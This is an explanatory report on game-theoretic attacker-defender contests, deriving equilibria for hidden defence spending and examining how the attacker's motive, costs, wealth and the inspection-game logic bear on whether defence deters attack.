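# Can spending on defence deter a determined attacker? Defence spending in two-player contests

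## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Contest theory is the branch of economics and game theory that studies rivals who spend money, effort or arms to win something at each other's expense. In many of these rivalries, an attacker wants something the defender has and the defender wants to keep it, as when a state claims its neighbour's territory, a firm launches a hostile takeover or a burglar breaks into a house. The defender has to decide how much to spend on protection, knowing that the money is gone whether or not an attack comes. Does that spending stop an attacker who badly wants to win? The answer depends on details such as whether the attacker can see the defence before deciding what to do.

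### A contest with ten units a side

An attacker and a defender each receive 10 units of money, and each decides, without seeing the other's choice, how many to spend on the fight. Neither gets that spending back. If the attacker spends more than the defender, the attacker wins and takes everything the defender did not spend. If the attacker spends the same or less, the defence holds and both players keep what they did not spend. Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2022), in *Conflict misperceptions between citizens and foreigners across the globe*, ran this contest with 12,863 people in 51 countries, with each unit worth one minute of the average wage in the player's country.

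Suppose the attacker spends 4 units and the defender spends 3. The attacker keeps 6, takes the defender's remaining 7 and ends with 13, while the defender ends with nothing. If the defender had also spent 4, both would have ended with 6.

Each player starts with an endowment, E, which is 10 here. If the attacker spends x and the defender spends y, a winning attacker takes the defender's remaining E − y, called the spoils. The attacker then has 2E − x − y and the defender has 0. If the attack fails, the attacker keeps E − x and the defender keeps E − y.

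Under these rules, each unit of defence raises the amount the attacker must spend to win and removes a unit from the spoils. Against a defence of 3, the attacker must spend 4 to gain 7, but against a defence of 5, the attacker must spend 6 to gain 5, which is a loss. *Equilibria of Attacker-Defender Games* (Méder, de Dreu and Gross, 2022) starts from the fact that a defensive response can reduce the value of what the attacker is after. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (2021) contains a model of an invasion in which the victor inherits a territory that the defender's own war effort has already depleted. In that model, the defender is more than twice as likely to win as the attacker, even when fighting costs both sides the same. This result does not depend on long supply lines or the expense of holding seized land, the usual explanations for the advantage of defence.

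The rule that turns the two sides' spending into each side's chance of winning is the contest success function. In the ten-unit contest it is brutally simple, since the attacker wins for certain by spending more and otherwise loses. This is a winner-take-all contest, which economists also know as an all-pay auction because losing bidders pay too. A gentler rule gives each side a chance of winning equal to its share of total fighting effort, so that an attacker who spends 6 against a defender's 4 wins 60% of the time. That is a ratio contest, and the rule comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. Both belong to one family, in which the attacker's chance of winning is

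xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ).

The exponent m measures how decisive a lead in spending is. With m = 1 the formula is the ratio contest. With m = 2 the same 6 against 4 gives the attacker about a 69% chance of winning, and as m grows without limit the higher spender's chance approaches certainty. De Dreu and Gross (2019), in *Revisiting the form and function of conflict*, describe the ten-unit contest as this limiting case, with ties going to the defender. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), reviewing the field in *Economics of Conflict*, knew of no empirical estimates of these functions, so modellers had to assume which rule and which value of m suited a real conflict.

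Game theory's standard answer to how the two players should choose is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. No pair of fixed amounts is an equilibrium in the ten-unit contest. If the attacker always spent 3, the defender would spend 3 and hold. The attacker would then do better with 4, the defender would match it, and the attacker would go to 5 and finish with 11 (5 kept and 6 taken). If the defender matched that too, spending a sixth unit would leave the attacker with 9, less than the original 10, so the attacker would spend nothing. The defender would then have no reason to spend anything either, and a single unit of attack would win all 10.

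De Dreu and Gross observe that the defender wants to match the attacker, while the attacker wants to mismatch the defender. A predictable player loses, so the equilibrium is in mixed strategies, which are plans that assign set probabilities to several actions. In this equilibrium, the attacker spends nothing two times in five.

### What it means for defence to work

People who say that a defence works may mean that it leads to fewer attacks, smaller attacks, fewer successful attacks, or more wealth for the defender. Reddmann, Pliskin and colleagues (2024) separate the first two in *Costly Peace and Wasteful Conflict*. They define conflict frequency as the share of rounds in which a player spends anything on conflict, and conflict magnitude as the average spending in those rounds. They report earnings separately.

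The four measures can lead to very different conclusions. The table shows ten rounds of the ten-unit contest at each of four levels of defence. The behaviour is invented for illustration, and the last two columns are calculated here from the payoff rule.

| Defence in each round | Attacks in ten rounds | Size of each attack | Successful attacks | Defender's average wealth at the end of a round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
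| 2 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

When a defender raises spending from 2 units to 3, the attacker attacks just as often and just as hard, so the extra unit deters nothing. But every attack now fails, and the defender's wealth more than doubles. A defender who spends 6 units faces half as many attacks as one who spends 2 and loses half as many contests, but each attack is more than twice as large and the defender ends up poorer. Spending 6 leaves 4 units in each of seven rounds, for a total of 28, while spending 2 leaves 8 units in each of four rounds, for a total of 32. A defender who spends all 10 units never loses a contest but has no wealth left.

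An attacker who spends 7 units to beat a defence of 6 gains only 4, a net loss of 3. De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues (2021), in *Political games of attack and defence*, report that laboratory players with 10 units still often spend more than 6, which a player who only wanted money should never do.

The difference between how often players attack and how much they spend when they do also appears in real data. De Dreu and Gross pooled three experiments with 85 attackers and 85 defenders and found that attackers spent less overall because they stayed out of some rounds. When they did attack, they spent about as much as defenders did when defending. This pattern would not be visible in attack spending averaged over all rounds.

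Strictly, "deter" refers to attacks that an attacker scales down or never makes, but a defender will usually care more about the last column of the table. De Dreu and colleagues also track the share of the two players' combined wealth that the fighting destroys. This is the natural measure for an outsider who cares about both sides equally, but it does not show whether the defence was worth what the defender spent on it.

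### Denial, punishment and determination

An attacker may hold off because the attack would probably fail or cost too much, which is called deterrence by denial. It may also hold off for fear of retaliation, which is called deterrence by punishment.

McGuire (2002), in *Property distribution and configurations of sovereign states*, splits the first idea in two. In his account, a country stays independent if conquering it would cost more than any aggressor can afford, or more than it is worth to the aggressor. The ten-unit contest has an example of each. An attacker with 10 units cannot afford to outspend a defence of 10. The attacker can beat a defence of 5, but winning costs more than it brings in.

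McGuire built on a 1974 proposal by the economist Earl Thompson that is closer to punishment. For Thompson, a country keeps its capital because it has committed itself in advance to inflict on any taker damage at least as great as the value of what is taken. Suppose the defender in the ten-unit contest can also destroy 6 of the attacker's units after any attack. Against a defence of 2, an attacker who spends 3 still wins and holds 15 units, but then loses 6 and ends with 9, one fewer than by staying at home.

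A threat of punishment may fail to deter because the attacker doubts that the defender will carry it out. The defender in this example has already lost everything, and carrying out the threat would recover none of it. Denial does not depend on a promise about later conduct, because the defender has already spent the money when the attack arrives, but the attacker must still know of the defence or guess at it to be discouraged. This report is about denial, so in the contests that follow a beaten attacker loses only what it spent on the attack.

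That leaves the word "determined" to define. It can mean that the attacker values the spoils highly. An ordinary attacker does best not to attack the earlier defence of 5. But an attacker who values one unit of the defender's wealth as much as two of their own can spend 6, keep 4 and take spoils worth 10 to them. They finish with the equivalent of 14 units, so the attack is well worth making.

It can also mean that attacking is cheap. If each unit of fighting strength costs the attacker half a unit of money, 6 units cost 3, and the attacker ends with 7 + 5 = 12.

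A single number, the motive-to-cost ratio κ (the Greek letter kappa), covers both cases. It is the attacker's value for a unit of spoils times the defender's cost of a unit of defence, divided by the attacker's cost of a unit of attack. In the plain contest all three quantities are 1, so κ = 1. In both of the examples just given, κ = 2. One attacker is greedy and the other is well equipped, but they would find the same defences worth attacking, at least until one of them ran out of money.

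In the third meaning, a determined attacker is one with little else to gain from. Suppose the attacker has 10 units and can also earn peacefully, paying a fixed cost of 8 for a reward of 12, which would leave it with 14. If the defender spends 3, an attack of 4 would win 7 but leave the attacker only 6 units, too few to pay the fixed cost. Its total would be 13, one less than from peace. Without the peaceful option, the same attack leaves it with 13 units instead of 10, so it now gains by attacking even though its tastes and weapons are the same. Reddmann and colleagues trace a version of this idea to John Maynard Keynes, who warned after the First World War that impoverishing Central Europe would invite vengeance.

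Wealth is a separate matter. A poor attacker may have little to fall back on but may also have little to attack with, and these two effects oppose each other.

### From Haavelmo to the attacker-defender contest

Economists noticed early that people can take goods instead of producing them. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, quote Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 divided self-interested action into "contract", which has the consent of the others affected, and "war", which does not. They also quote Vilfredo Pareto, who in 1906 distinguished producing goods from appropriating goods that others had produced. Neither remark led to a theory of conflict, and for most of the following century economists assumed that property was secure and cost nothing to protect.

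Trygve Haavelmo, a Norwegian better known for his work on statistical methods in economics, was probably the first to model the choice between production and appropriation. He did so in a 1954 book about why some regions of the world are so much richer than others. According to the University of Oslo's *main research areas* page, the book anticipated later research on strategic behaviour between countries. Garfinkel and Skaperdas judge that this part of his work had "no discernible impact", in sharp contrast to the rest.

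The subject revived towards the end of the century, mainly through the American economists Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Hirshleifer complained that mainstream economics ignored one of the two ways of making a living, which is to take what somebody else has made. He included lawsuits, strikes and takeover battles in this, as well as war. His questions were close to the one in this report. He asked whether greater wealth and better productive opportunities lead people to settle peacefully, and what happens as the means of fighting become more destructive.

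Much of this early work gave each side a single stock of "guns", used for both seizing and protecting. Such a model can't show whether defence deters attack, because the defender's guns are also a threat. *Swords or Plowshares* (Grossman and Kim, 1995) separates offensive weapons, used for predation, from fortifications, which protect against it. It focuses on whether a "nonaggressive equilibrium" is possible, in which nobody spends on offensive weapons and property is fully secure. Its contest success function also allows equal spending to favour one side. In the general form, the attacker's effort has weight φ and the defender's has weight 1 − φ, so if φ is one third, equal effort gives the attacker a one-in-three chance of success.

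The separation did not become universal. McGuire's model of 2002 still assumes, for simplicity, that one military budget provides both attack and defence.

The psychologists De Dreu and Gross studied the distinction in the laboratory. They noted that more than two thirds of some 2,000 militarised disputes between states since 1816 were between a state that wanted change and one that did not, whereas the games researchers normally used to study conflict gave both players the same motives. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, a player may turn on the other out of greed or fear, and the choice looks the same either way. In their attacker-defender contest, the ten-unit game above, the attacker can only be trying to gain and the defender can only be trying not to lose.

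They complained that earlier theory had mostly neglected the difference, which is truer of psychology than of economics, and they listed Grossman and Kim among the exceptions. They added a game simple enough for thousands of people to play for money, with a theoretical benchmark to compare the players' choices against. In *The attack and defense games*, a commentary published with their article, Sheremeta (2019) accepted that the players' opposed aims lead to a mixed-strategy equilibrium but cautioned that "behavioral considerations" could shift it heavily.

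## Hidden defence when the higher spender wins

In the ten-unit contest, the equilibrium attacker spends nothing two times in five. Deriving the rest of the equilibrium takes two short steps of algebra, which are easier if each player's endowment is 1, so that every amount is a share of what a player started with. De Dreu and colleagues note that the predictions do not depend on the size of the endowment as long as both players have the same amount.

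The attacker spends a and the defender spends d. If a is greater than d, the attacker ends with 2 − a − d and the defender with nothing. Otherwise, the attacker keeps 1 − a and the defender keeps 1 − d. The defence is hidden, so the attacker chooses a without seeing d.

### A contest with two choices per side

As in the ten-unit contest, no pair of fixed amounts is stable, because the defender wants to match the attacker and the attacker wants to avoid being matched. The attacker now gains from attacking only when the defence d is below one half. An attack just above d then leaves it with almost 2 − 2d, more than the 1 it would have if it didn't attack.

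The mixed strategies that solve the problem are easiest to see in a version with only two choices per side. De Dreu and Gross devised it, and Chowdhury (2019), in *The Attack and Defense Mechanisms*, sets it out with these payoffs, the defender's first in each cell:

| | Attacker stays out | Attacker attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defender does not defend | 2, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Defender defends | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

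If the attacker attacks half the time, the defender averages 1 whether or not it defends. If the defender defends half the time, the attacker averages 1 whether or not it attacks. Neither can gain by changing its plan, so these strategies are an equilibrium. Each player's probabilities leave the other indifferent between its options. The full contest works the same way, except that each side spreads its probability over a range of spending amounts.

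### Deriving the two mixes

The defender's mix has to leave the attacker indifferent. Consider an attacker who already plans to spend a and thinks of adding a tiny extra amount, h. The extra costs h for certain. It changes the result only if the defence happens to lie in the narrow band between a and a + h, in which case the attacker now wins spoils of about 1 − a. The chance that the defence lies in that band is h times the density, which is the probability per unit of spending at that point. For the gain to equal the cost, the density times 1 − a must equal 1. At every level d that the defender uses, then,

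density of defence = 1/(1 − d).

The density rises with d, so the defender chooses heavy defences more often than light ones. Adding it up from zero gives the chance that the defence is d or less, which is ln(1/(1 − d)), where ln is the natural logarithm. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, and this one reaches 1 when 1/(1 − d) equals Euler's number e. The defender therefore never spends more than

1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632.

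This is the full-security level, the smallest defence that no equilibrium attack can beat. According to De Dreu and colleagues, the highest reasonable spending approaches the same figure as its limit.

The attacker's mix has to leave the defender indifferent. A defender who spends d ends with 1 − d if the attack is no bigger than d, and with nothing otherwise. Write F(d) for the chance that the attacker spends d or less. The defender's average wealth is then (1 − d) × F(d), and it must be the same at every level the defender uses. At the full-security level F is 1 and the defender keeps 1/e, so the average is 1/e everywhere, and

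F(d) = (1/e)/(1 − d).

Setting d to zero gives the chance that the attacker spends nothing at all, which is 1/e, or about 37%.

The attacker spends nothing with positive probability, but the defender does not. If the defender did, an attacker could exploit that with almost no money and would never stay out, so a defender who spent nothing would always lose. An attacker who spends nothing risks no such loss, because nobody is trying to rob it.

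### Who wins, and who pays

All the averages follow from these two formulas. They are calculated here as shares of one endowment.

- The defender spends 1/e, or 37%, on average.
- The attacker spends 1 − 2/e, or 26%, on average, counting the rounds in which it stays out.
- The attacker wins 1/e, or 37%, of all contests.
- The defender ends with 1/e, or 37%, on average.

An attack beats a defence of d with probability 1 − F(d), which is 63% against no defence and zero against full security. Averaging this probability over the defender's mix gives a winning rate of 1 − (1/e)(e − 1) = 1/e.

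A defender who starts with 100 therefore spends about 37 on defence, loses 26 to successful attackers and keeps 37. The attacker spends 26 and takes 26, so it still has 100. It gains nothing on average because an attacker who is willing to stay out some of the time cannot expect more from attacking than from staying out. The fighting destroys 63 of the 200 units the two started with, and on average the defender bears the whole loss.

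Most attacks succeed, even though the attacker wins only 37% of contests. The attacker attacks in 63% of contests, and 58% of those attacks succeed. The defender survives 63% of contests, because no attack comes in 37% and the defence beats one in 26%. Successful attacks mostly meet small defences. The average defence is 28% of the endowment in contests the defender loses and 42% in those it survives.

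Much of this happens because defence spending shrinks the spoils. Sheremeta likens the contest to an all-pay auction with externalities, in which one bidder's spending changes what the other stands to win. Suppose instead that the two sides fought over a separate prize worth 1, held by the defender and unaffected by defence spending. The same two steps then give both players a uniform density of 1 from zero to the whole endowment. The attacker never stays out, each side spends half its endowment on average, and each wins half the time. Compared with that benchmark, the shrinking spoils cut the attacker's average spending almost in half and lead it to stay out of more than a third of contests.

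### The ten-unit contest in whole numbers

People in experiments cannot spend exactly 0.632 of an endowment of ten indivisible units. Romano and colleagues give the unique equilibrium for this case, and the table shows it alongside what the defender keeps at each spending level.

| Units spent | Attacker's probability | Chance the attack is this size or less | Defender's wealth if it spends this and holds | Defender's probability |
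|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 10 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.044 | 0.444 | 9 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.500 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.071 | 0.571 | 7 | 0.143 |
| 4 | 0.095 | 0.667 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.133 | 0.800 | 5 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 4 | 0.154 |

Multiplying the third column by the fourth gives 4 in every row, so the defender averages 4 units whichever of these amounts it picks. A defence of 7 would leave it with only 3.

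Beating each level of defence from 0 to 5 is worth exactly one unit to the attacker on average. A defence of 2, for example, occurs one time in eight and yields spoils of 8. An attack of 3 beats defences of 0, 1 and 2, so it brings in 3 on average and costs 3. Attacks up to 6 break even in the same way. An attack of 7 also beats a defence of 6, but that defence occurs only 15% of the time and leaves 4 units to take. The attack brings in about 6.6 on average and costs 7, so the attacker never uses it.

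De Dreu and colleagues describe the attacker's pattern as bimodal, with a high probability of no attack and a low probability of a weak one. An attacker spends 1, 2 or 3 units in 17% of contests and 6 units in 20%. Attacks of 6 units account for half of the attacker's victories.

On average the attacker spends 2.62 units and the defender 3.38, a total of 6 of the 20 they began with. The attacker wins 34% of contests, calculated by multiplying the probability of each size of attack by the chance that the defence is smaller, then adding the products. The attack fails in another 26% of contests, and there is no attack in the remaining 40%.

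That agrees with *Equilibria of Attacker-Defender Games*, in which Méder and colleagues report that attackers with equal endowments win "about a third" of games in equilibrium. The exact figure depends on how finely the players can divide their money. It is 34% with ten units and 36.7% with a hundred, and it levels off at 36.8% as the units get smaller. De Dreu and colleagues put the theoretical figure at 30%, which is lower than their own payoff rule gives at ten units. *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans* reports a similar equilibrium rate, 32.45%, for two groups of three with 20 units per member. Free-riding inside the groups makes that a different game, so the agreement may be partly luck.

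### Why full security does not last

A defender that always spent 6 units would be left with 4 for certain, the same amount the equilibrium mix leaves it on average. Switching to 6 units every time would therefore not lower its average payoff, and it would never lose to an attacker who kept to the equilibrium.

If attackers are certain that a defender will spend 6, they will not attack. The defender could then spend nothing and keep 10 units instead of 4. Attackers who understand this will soon stop believing that defenders are always fully secure. In equilibrium, there must be enough attacks to make defence worth paying for, and enough defence that attackers can do no better than break even.

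A single defender cannot deter an attack by secretly spending more, because the attacker cannot see the extra spending. Raising a hidden defence from 2 units to 3 lifts the chance of holding out from 50% to 57%, but it does not change whether an attack comes. Attackers respond to the range of spending they expect from defenders in general, so the possibility of a heavy defence helps discourage them even when a particular defender has not bought one.

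Secrecy of this kind is valuable to both sides. An attacker who could secretly learn the defence before choosing would attack only when it was below half the endowment, and would spend just more than the defender. Averaged over the defender's mix, this would gain an attacker who otherwise breaks even 1 − ln 2, or 31%, of the endowment. A defender with secret warning of the attack would match it every time and end with 74% of the endowment instead of 37%.

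De Dreu and colleagues argue that attackers in particular have an interest in surveillance and espionage, because they have a wider and more extreme range of options. But with these numbers, the defender gains slightly more from a good informant. The comparison assumes that the other side never finds out about the informant. If it did, it would change its own spending.

### Changing the assumptions

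All of these figures assume two players with equal money and equally effective spending. *Do people always invest less in attack than defense?* (2019) lists unequal endowments and costs among the factors that could make attacking more attractive than defending, and those need separate treatment. The rules also assume that players care only about average money, that ties go to the defender and that a beaten defender loses everything. The table shows how changing each of these three assumptions affects the equilibrium. All the figures were calculated for this report, and amounts are shares of one endowment.

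| Rule | Full-security level | Attacker stays out | Average defence | Average attack | Attacker wins | Defender ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard contest, divisible money | 63% | 37% | 37% | 26% | 37% | 37% |
| Cautious defender | 63% | 61% | 37% | 15% | 21% | 48% |
| Both players cautious | 64% | 60% | 35% | 16% | 23% | 48% |
| Ten units, ties to the defender | 60% | 40% | 34% | 26% | 34% | 40% |
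| Ten units, ties to the attacker | 70% | 33% | 40% | 30% | 46% | 30% |
| Winner takes only half of what is left | 39% | 21% | 21% | 18% | 43% | 61% |

Romano and colleagues derive their equilibrium for players who are selfish and risk-neutral, meaning that they judge a gamble only by its average payoff. This is a strong assumption for a defender. In the ten-unit contest, spending 6 leaves 4 units for certain, while spending 2 leaves 8 units half the time and nothing otherwise. The averages are equal, but many people would take the certain 4. Chowdhury sees the same feature in the two-choice game and argues that players there pick defence because it carries no risk.

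In equilibrium, a defender who dislikes risk spends the same as one who does not, but faces far fewer attacks. Suppose the defender values an amount of money by its square root, a common way to represent dislike of risk. A certain 4 is then worth 2, and an even chance of 8 is worth only 1.41. The defender will still be willing to spend 2 only if the chance of an attack of 2 or less rises from 50% to about 71%, so attacks must become rarer. The defender's own mix of spending levels does not change, because only the attacker's indifference determines it. With fewer attacks, the defender loses about one contest in five.

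This is the least believable result in the table. It requires attackers to know how cautious the defender is and to hold back for that reason, while the defender does nothing differently. The more natural guess is that a nervous defender buys more protection. Chowdhury asked for experiments on the winner-take-all contest that measure the players' attitudes to risk, which would help to distinguish between these predictions. Risk neutrality is probably close enough for stakes like the ten minutes' wages in the study by Romano and colleagues, but it is much harder to justify for a state or a firm that could lose everything.

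Players may also want things other than money. Sheremeta lists spite, dislike of inequality, fear of regret and the pleasure of winning, and warns that their effect in this game is unclear without proper analysis. The pleasure of winning is easy to add to the model. If winning is worth a tenth of the endowment to the attacker, the full-security level rises from 63% to 70%.

The defender wins when both sides spend the same amount. If money is divisible, such ties almost never happen, and the equilibrium outcomes are the same whoever wins them. With ten whole units, ties are common. Giving them to the attacker instead raises its winning rate from 34% to 46% and reduces the defender's remaining wealth by a quarter. Under that rule, a defender who spends nothing loses even to an attacker who spends nothing, so the defender always has to spend at least one unit.

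The effect fades as the units get smaller, and with a hundred units a side the two tie rules give winning rates within one percentage point of each other. Some of the defender's advantage in the ten-unit game comes from the coarse units combined with a tie rule that favours the defender, which weakens the game as evidence that defenders have a natural advantage.

De Dreu and Gross quote the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, who explained that a rabbit outruns a fox because the rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner. The contest has the same imbalance because a defeated defender loses everything, but real defeats are often partial. A burglar rarely takes everything in a house, and a state can lose a province and survive.

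Suppose a winning attacker takes only half of what the defender has left. Extra spending now gains the attacker half as much, so the defender's spending must have density 2/(1 − d) to keep the attacker indifferent, and the defender never spends more than 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39%, of its resources. The defender also has less to lose, so attacks must be more frequent to make defence worthwhile. The attacker stays out 21% of the time, down from 37% when it takes everything left, and wins 43% of contests.

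In this contest, a defender who can put half of its remaining wealth beyond an attacker's reach ends with 61% of its endowment instead of 37%. It does worse by the usual tests of deterrence, because it spends less, is attacked more often and loses more often. But it gains more from this protection than it could from any amount of hidden spending on defence.

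## Richer, poorer and more determined attackers

The equilibrium so far assumes that the attacker has as much money as the defender and that κ, the motive-to-cost ratio, is 1. Many attackers are greedier or better armed, which raises κ, and many are poorer. The figures for the spending contest in this section were calculated for this report from the payoff rules.

### A stronger motive

Assume for now that the attacker can afford any attack it might want to make. The defender has wealth 1 and secretly spends d of it. Let v be the attacker's value for a unit of spoils, and let c_A and c_D be the cost of a unit of fighting strength to the attacker and the defender respectively. Then κ = v × c_D / c_A, and beating a defence of d costs the attacker just over d × c_A / c_D.

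The argument from the equal contest carries over with two changes. Raising the reach of an attack by a tiny amount, h, now costs h × c_A / c_D, and spoils of 1 − d are worth v × (1 − d) to the attacker. Keeping the attacker indifferent therefore requires

density of defence = 1 / (κ × (1 − d)).

A higher κ lowers the defender's probability density at every level of defence, so the range of defences must extend higher for the total probability to reach 1. The top of the range is the new full-security level, 1 − 1/e^κ. A defender who spends that much is certain to keep 1/e^κ. Every other defence in the mix must give the same average payoff, so a defence of d must hold with probability (1/e^κ) / (1 − d).

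Two integrals give the results that matter most. Averaging d over the defender's density gives the average share of wealth spent on defence. Averaging the chance that a defence fails over the same density gives the attacker's win rate. Both come to

1 − (1 − 1/e^κ) / κ.

The two numbers are equal because of a symmetry in the defender's mix. The share of wealth a defender has left after paying for defence, multiplied by its chance of keeping that share, is always 1/e^κ. The share and the chance both range from 1/e^κ to 1, with one falling as the other rises, and the mix gives them the same distribution, so they have the same average.

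| κ | Full-security level | Attacker stays out | Average defence | Attacker wins | Lost to the attacker | Defender ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 61% | 21% | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 1 | 63% | 37% | 37% | 37% | 26% | 37% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% | 57% | 57% | 30% | 14% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 75% | 75% | 23% | 2% |

Against an attacker with κ = 2, a defender with 100 units spends 57 on average, loses 30 and keeps 14 (rounded figures). The attacker still strikes in 86% of contests and wins most of them. As in the equal contest, it gains nothing on average by its own valuation. At κ = 4 the attacker wins three contests in four but takes less than at κ = 2 because so little is left to take.

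Suppose that an analyst has records of many such contests, some with κ = 0.5 and some with κ = 2, and does not know which is which. Defenders in the first group spend 21% of their wealth and lose 21% of their contests. In the second group both figures are 57%. Heavier defence therefore goes with more successful attacks across the groups, even though it holds more often within each group. Against attackers with κ = 2, for example, a defence of 30% holds 19% of the time and one of 60% holds 34% of the time. The pattern across groups appears because the attacker's motive drives both the spending and the losses. An analyst who overlooks the motive might wrongly conclude that defence is useless or even provocative. Anyone who wants to learn from field data whether defence deters attack therefore has to measure the motive as well, which is hard.

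Cheaper defence helps the defender. If the price of a unit of defensive strength halves, κ falls from 1 to 0.5. The defender then spends 21% of its wealth instead of 37% but still gets about 16% more strength. The attacker's win rate falls to 21%, and the defender ends with 61% of its wealth. Halving the price of attack instead has the opposite effect and leaves the defender with 14%. If both prices halve, κ stays the same, and both sides buy twice as much strength with the same result.

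### What the attacker can afford

A greedy attacker and a well-equipped one with the same κ win equally often but need different amounts of money. At κ = 2, the greedy attacker must be able to spend 86% of the defender's wealth, while one whose weapons cost half as much needs only 43%. The contest is different if the attacker can't reach the full-security level.

With κ = 1 again and the defender's wealth still 1, the attacker now has wealth w. If w is at least 0.63, the attacker can afford every attack in the equilibrium mix and nothing changes. Below that, its budget rules out some of those attacks. The defender wins ties, so it can make itself completely safe by spending w and is sure of keeping 1 − w.

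The same indifference conditions then give the rest:

- A defence of d holds with probability (1 − w)/(1 − d), so the attacker stays out with probability 1 − w.
- The defender's density is still 1/(1 − d) up to w. This adds up to only ln(1/(1 − w)), and the remaining probability falls on a defence of exactly w.
- The attacker's win rate is ln(1/(1 − w)) − w.

At w = 0.5, for example, the defender chooses the unbeatable defence 31% of the time. The attacker stays out of half the contests and wins 19% of all contests (0.69 − 0.50).

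| Attacker's wealth (defender has 1) | Attacker stays out | Attack spending, share of attacker's own wealth | Average defence | Attacker wins | Defender ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 14% | 22% | 4% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 31% | 35% | 19% | 50% |
| 0.63 | 37% | 42% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 1 | 37% | 26% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 37% | 13% | 37% | 37% | 37% |

Méder and colleagues report that attackers become particularly aggressive when they are about one-third poorer than defenders, and De Dreu and colleagues find that conflict intensity peaks at the same point. The third column explains this pattern. In the formulas, the peak comes at w = 0.63, where the attacker spends 42% of its wealth. A richer attacker spends the same amount, 0.26 of the defender's wealth, which is a smaller share of its own wealth.

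De Dreu and colleagues explain the decline by the low potential gains when the attacker has at least as much as the defender. These gains are low only relative to what the attacker already owns, since the spoils are the same size. The result resembles Hirshleifer's paradox of power, in which poorer contestants tend to put a larger share of their resources into fighting, though his version concerns contests decided partly by chance.

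De Dreu and colleagues also conclude that differences in power barely affect how often attackers win. This holds above w = 0.63, but they note that below that level the win rate rises steeply with w. Cutting an attacker's wealth from 2 to 1 would not help the defender, while cutting it from 1 to 0.5 would halve the attacker's win rate and raise the defender's final wealth from 37% to 50%. Making the defender richer has the same effect as making the attacker poorer. Once the defender has more than about 1.6 times the attacker's wealth, it ends on average with exactly the difference between the two, so a defender with 300 facing an attacker with 100 ends with an average of 200.

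Greed and cheap weapons have the same effect when an attacker has plenty of money, but opposite effects when it is poor. An attacker with half the defender's wealth wins 19% of contests at κ = 1. If its weapons become half as expensive, it can reach the full-security level again and wins 57%. If it instead values the spoils twice as much, its win rate drops to 10%. It still attacks in half of all contests, but the defender now chooses the unbeatable defence 65% of the time instead of 31%. Average defence rises from 35% of wealth to 42%, so among poor attackers who differ only in greed, heavier defence goes with fewer successful attacks.

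### Whose stakes matter

Wanting the spoils more leaves an attacker's own behaviour unchanged, which seems perverse. The reason is easier to see in the two-choice contest, now with general stakes. An attack costs the attacker K and brings in S if the target is undefended. A defence costs the defender C and always holds. If an undefended target is attacked, the defender loses L. We assume that S is larger than K and L is larger than C, since otherwise one side would have nothing to decide.

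The attacker is indifferent when the chance of finding no defence, times S, equals K. The defender is indifferent when the chance of an attack, times L, equals C. In equilibrium, then,

chance of defending = 1 − K/S,

chance of attacking = C/L.

Each side's formula contains only the other side's stakes. With the earlier payoffs, K and C are 1 and S and L are 2, so each side acts half the time. If S, the attacker's prize, rises to 3, the defender defends 67% of the time and the attacker still attacks half the time, so successful attacks fall from 25% of rounds to 17%. The larger prize gives the attacker more reason to attack, and the extra defence exactly offsets this. If the defender defended any less often, the attacker would attack every time, and a defender who knew that would always defend.

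Political scientists know this logic from the inspection game, in which one player decides whether to break a rule and the other whether to check. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) contrasts taking an umbrella with speeding. A person can decide whether to take an umbrella by weighing the odds of rain, which don't depend on the decision, whereas police officers respond to what drivers do. Tsebelis called the error of treating an opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy. He also pointed out that when a game has no equilibrium in fixed actions, a change in one player's payoffs alters the other player's strategy.

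An invented example shows what this means for penalties. A driver gains 20 by speeding on an unpatrolled road and loses 60, after the fine, on a patrolled one. The driver is indifferent when police patrol 25% of the time, since 0.75 × 20 = 0.25 × 60. If a higher fine raises the loss to 180, drivers are indifferent at a patrol rate of 10%, and the police can use the time they save for something else. The share of drivers who speed depends on the police's own payoffs. If a patrol loses 1 when it finds no speeders and gains 4 when it catches one, the police are indifferent when 20% of drivers speed, whatever the fine.

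In a later article, Tsebelis (1990) extended the argument to crime in general and concluded that, under a wide range of conditions, harsher penalties have no effect on offending in equilibrium. The gain from crime likewise has no effect, and *Finite population dynamics resolve the central paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) treats these two results as a paradox that undermines deterrence policy.

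The result depends on police cutting back their patrols when fines rise. If the patrol rate stayed at 25% after the increase, a driver would lose 30 on average by speeding, and nobody would speed. A harsher fine might therefore work until police adjust their schedules. The result also depends on the payoffs. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, split the game's payoffs into their components, used empirical studies to set them, and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending.

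The spending contest falls between these cases. When the attacker's budget binds, the attacker's mix depends only on the two sides' wealth, and greed changes only the defence, as in the inspection game. When money is plentiful, greed also changes the attacker's behaviour, though indirectly. A greedier attacker would be willing to beat heavier defences, so safety costs the defender more and leaves it with less. The attacker's mix must hold the defender to that lower amount at every level of spending, which requires more frequent attacks. In the two-choice game, safety has a fixed price, C, so greed does not affect the attacker in this way.

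### Does attack usually fail?

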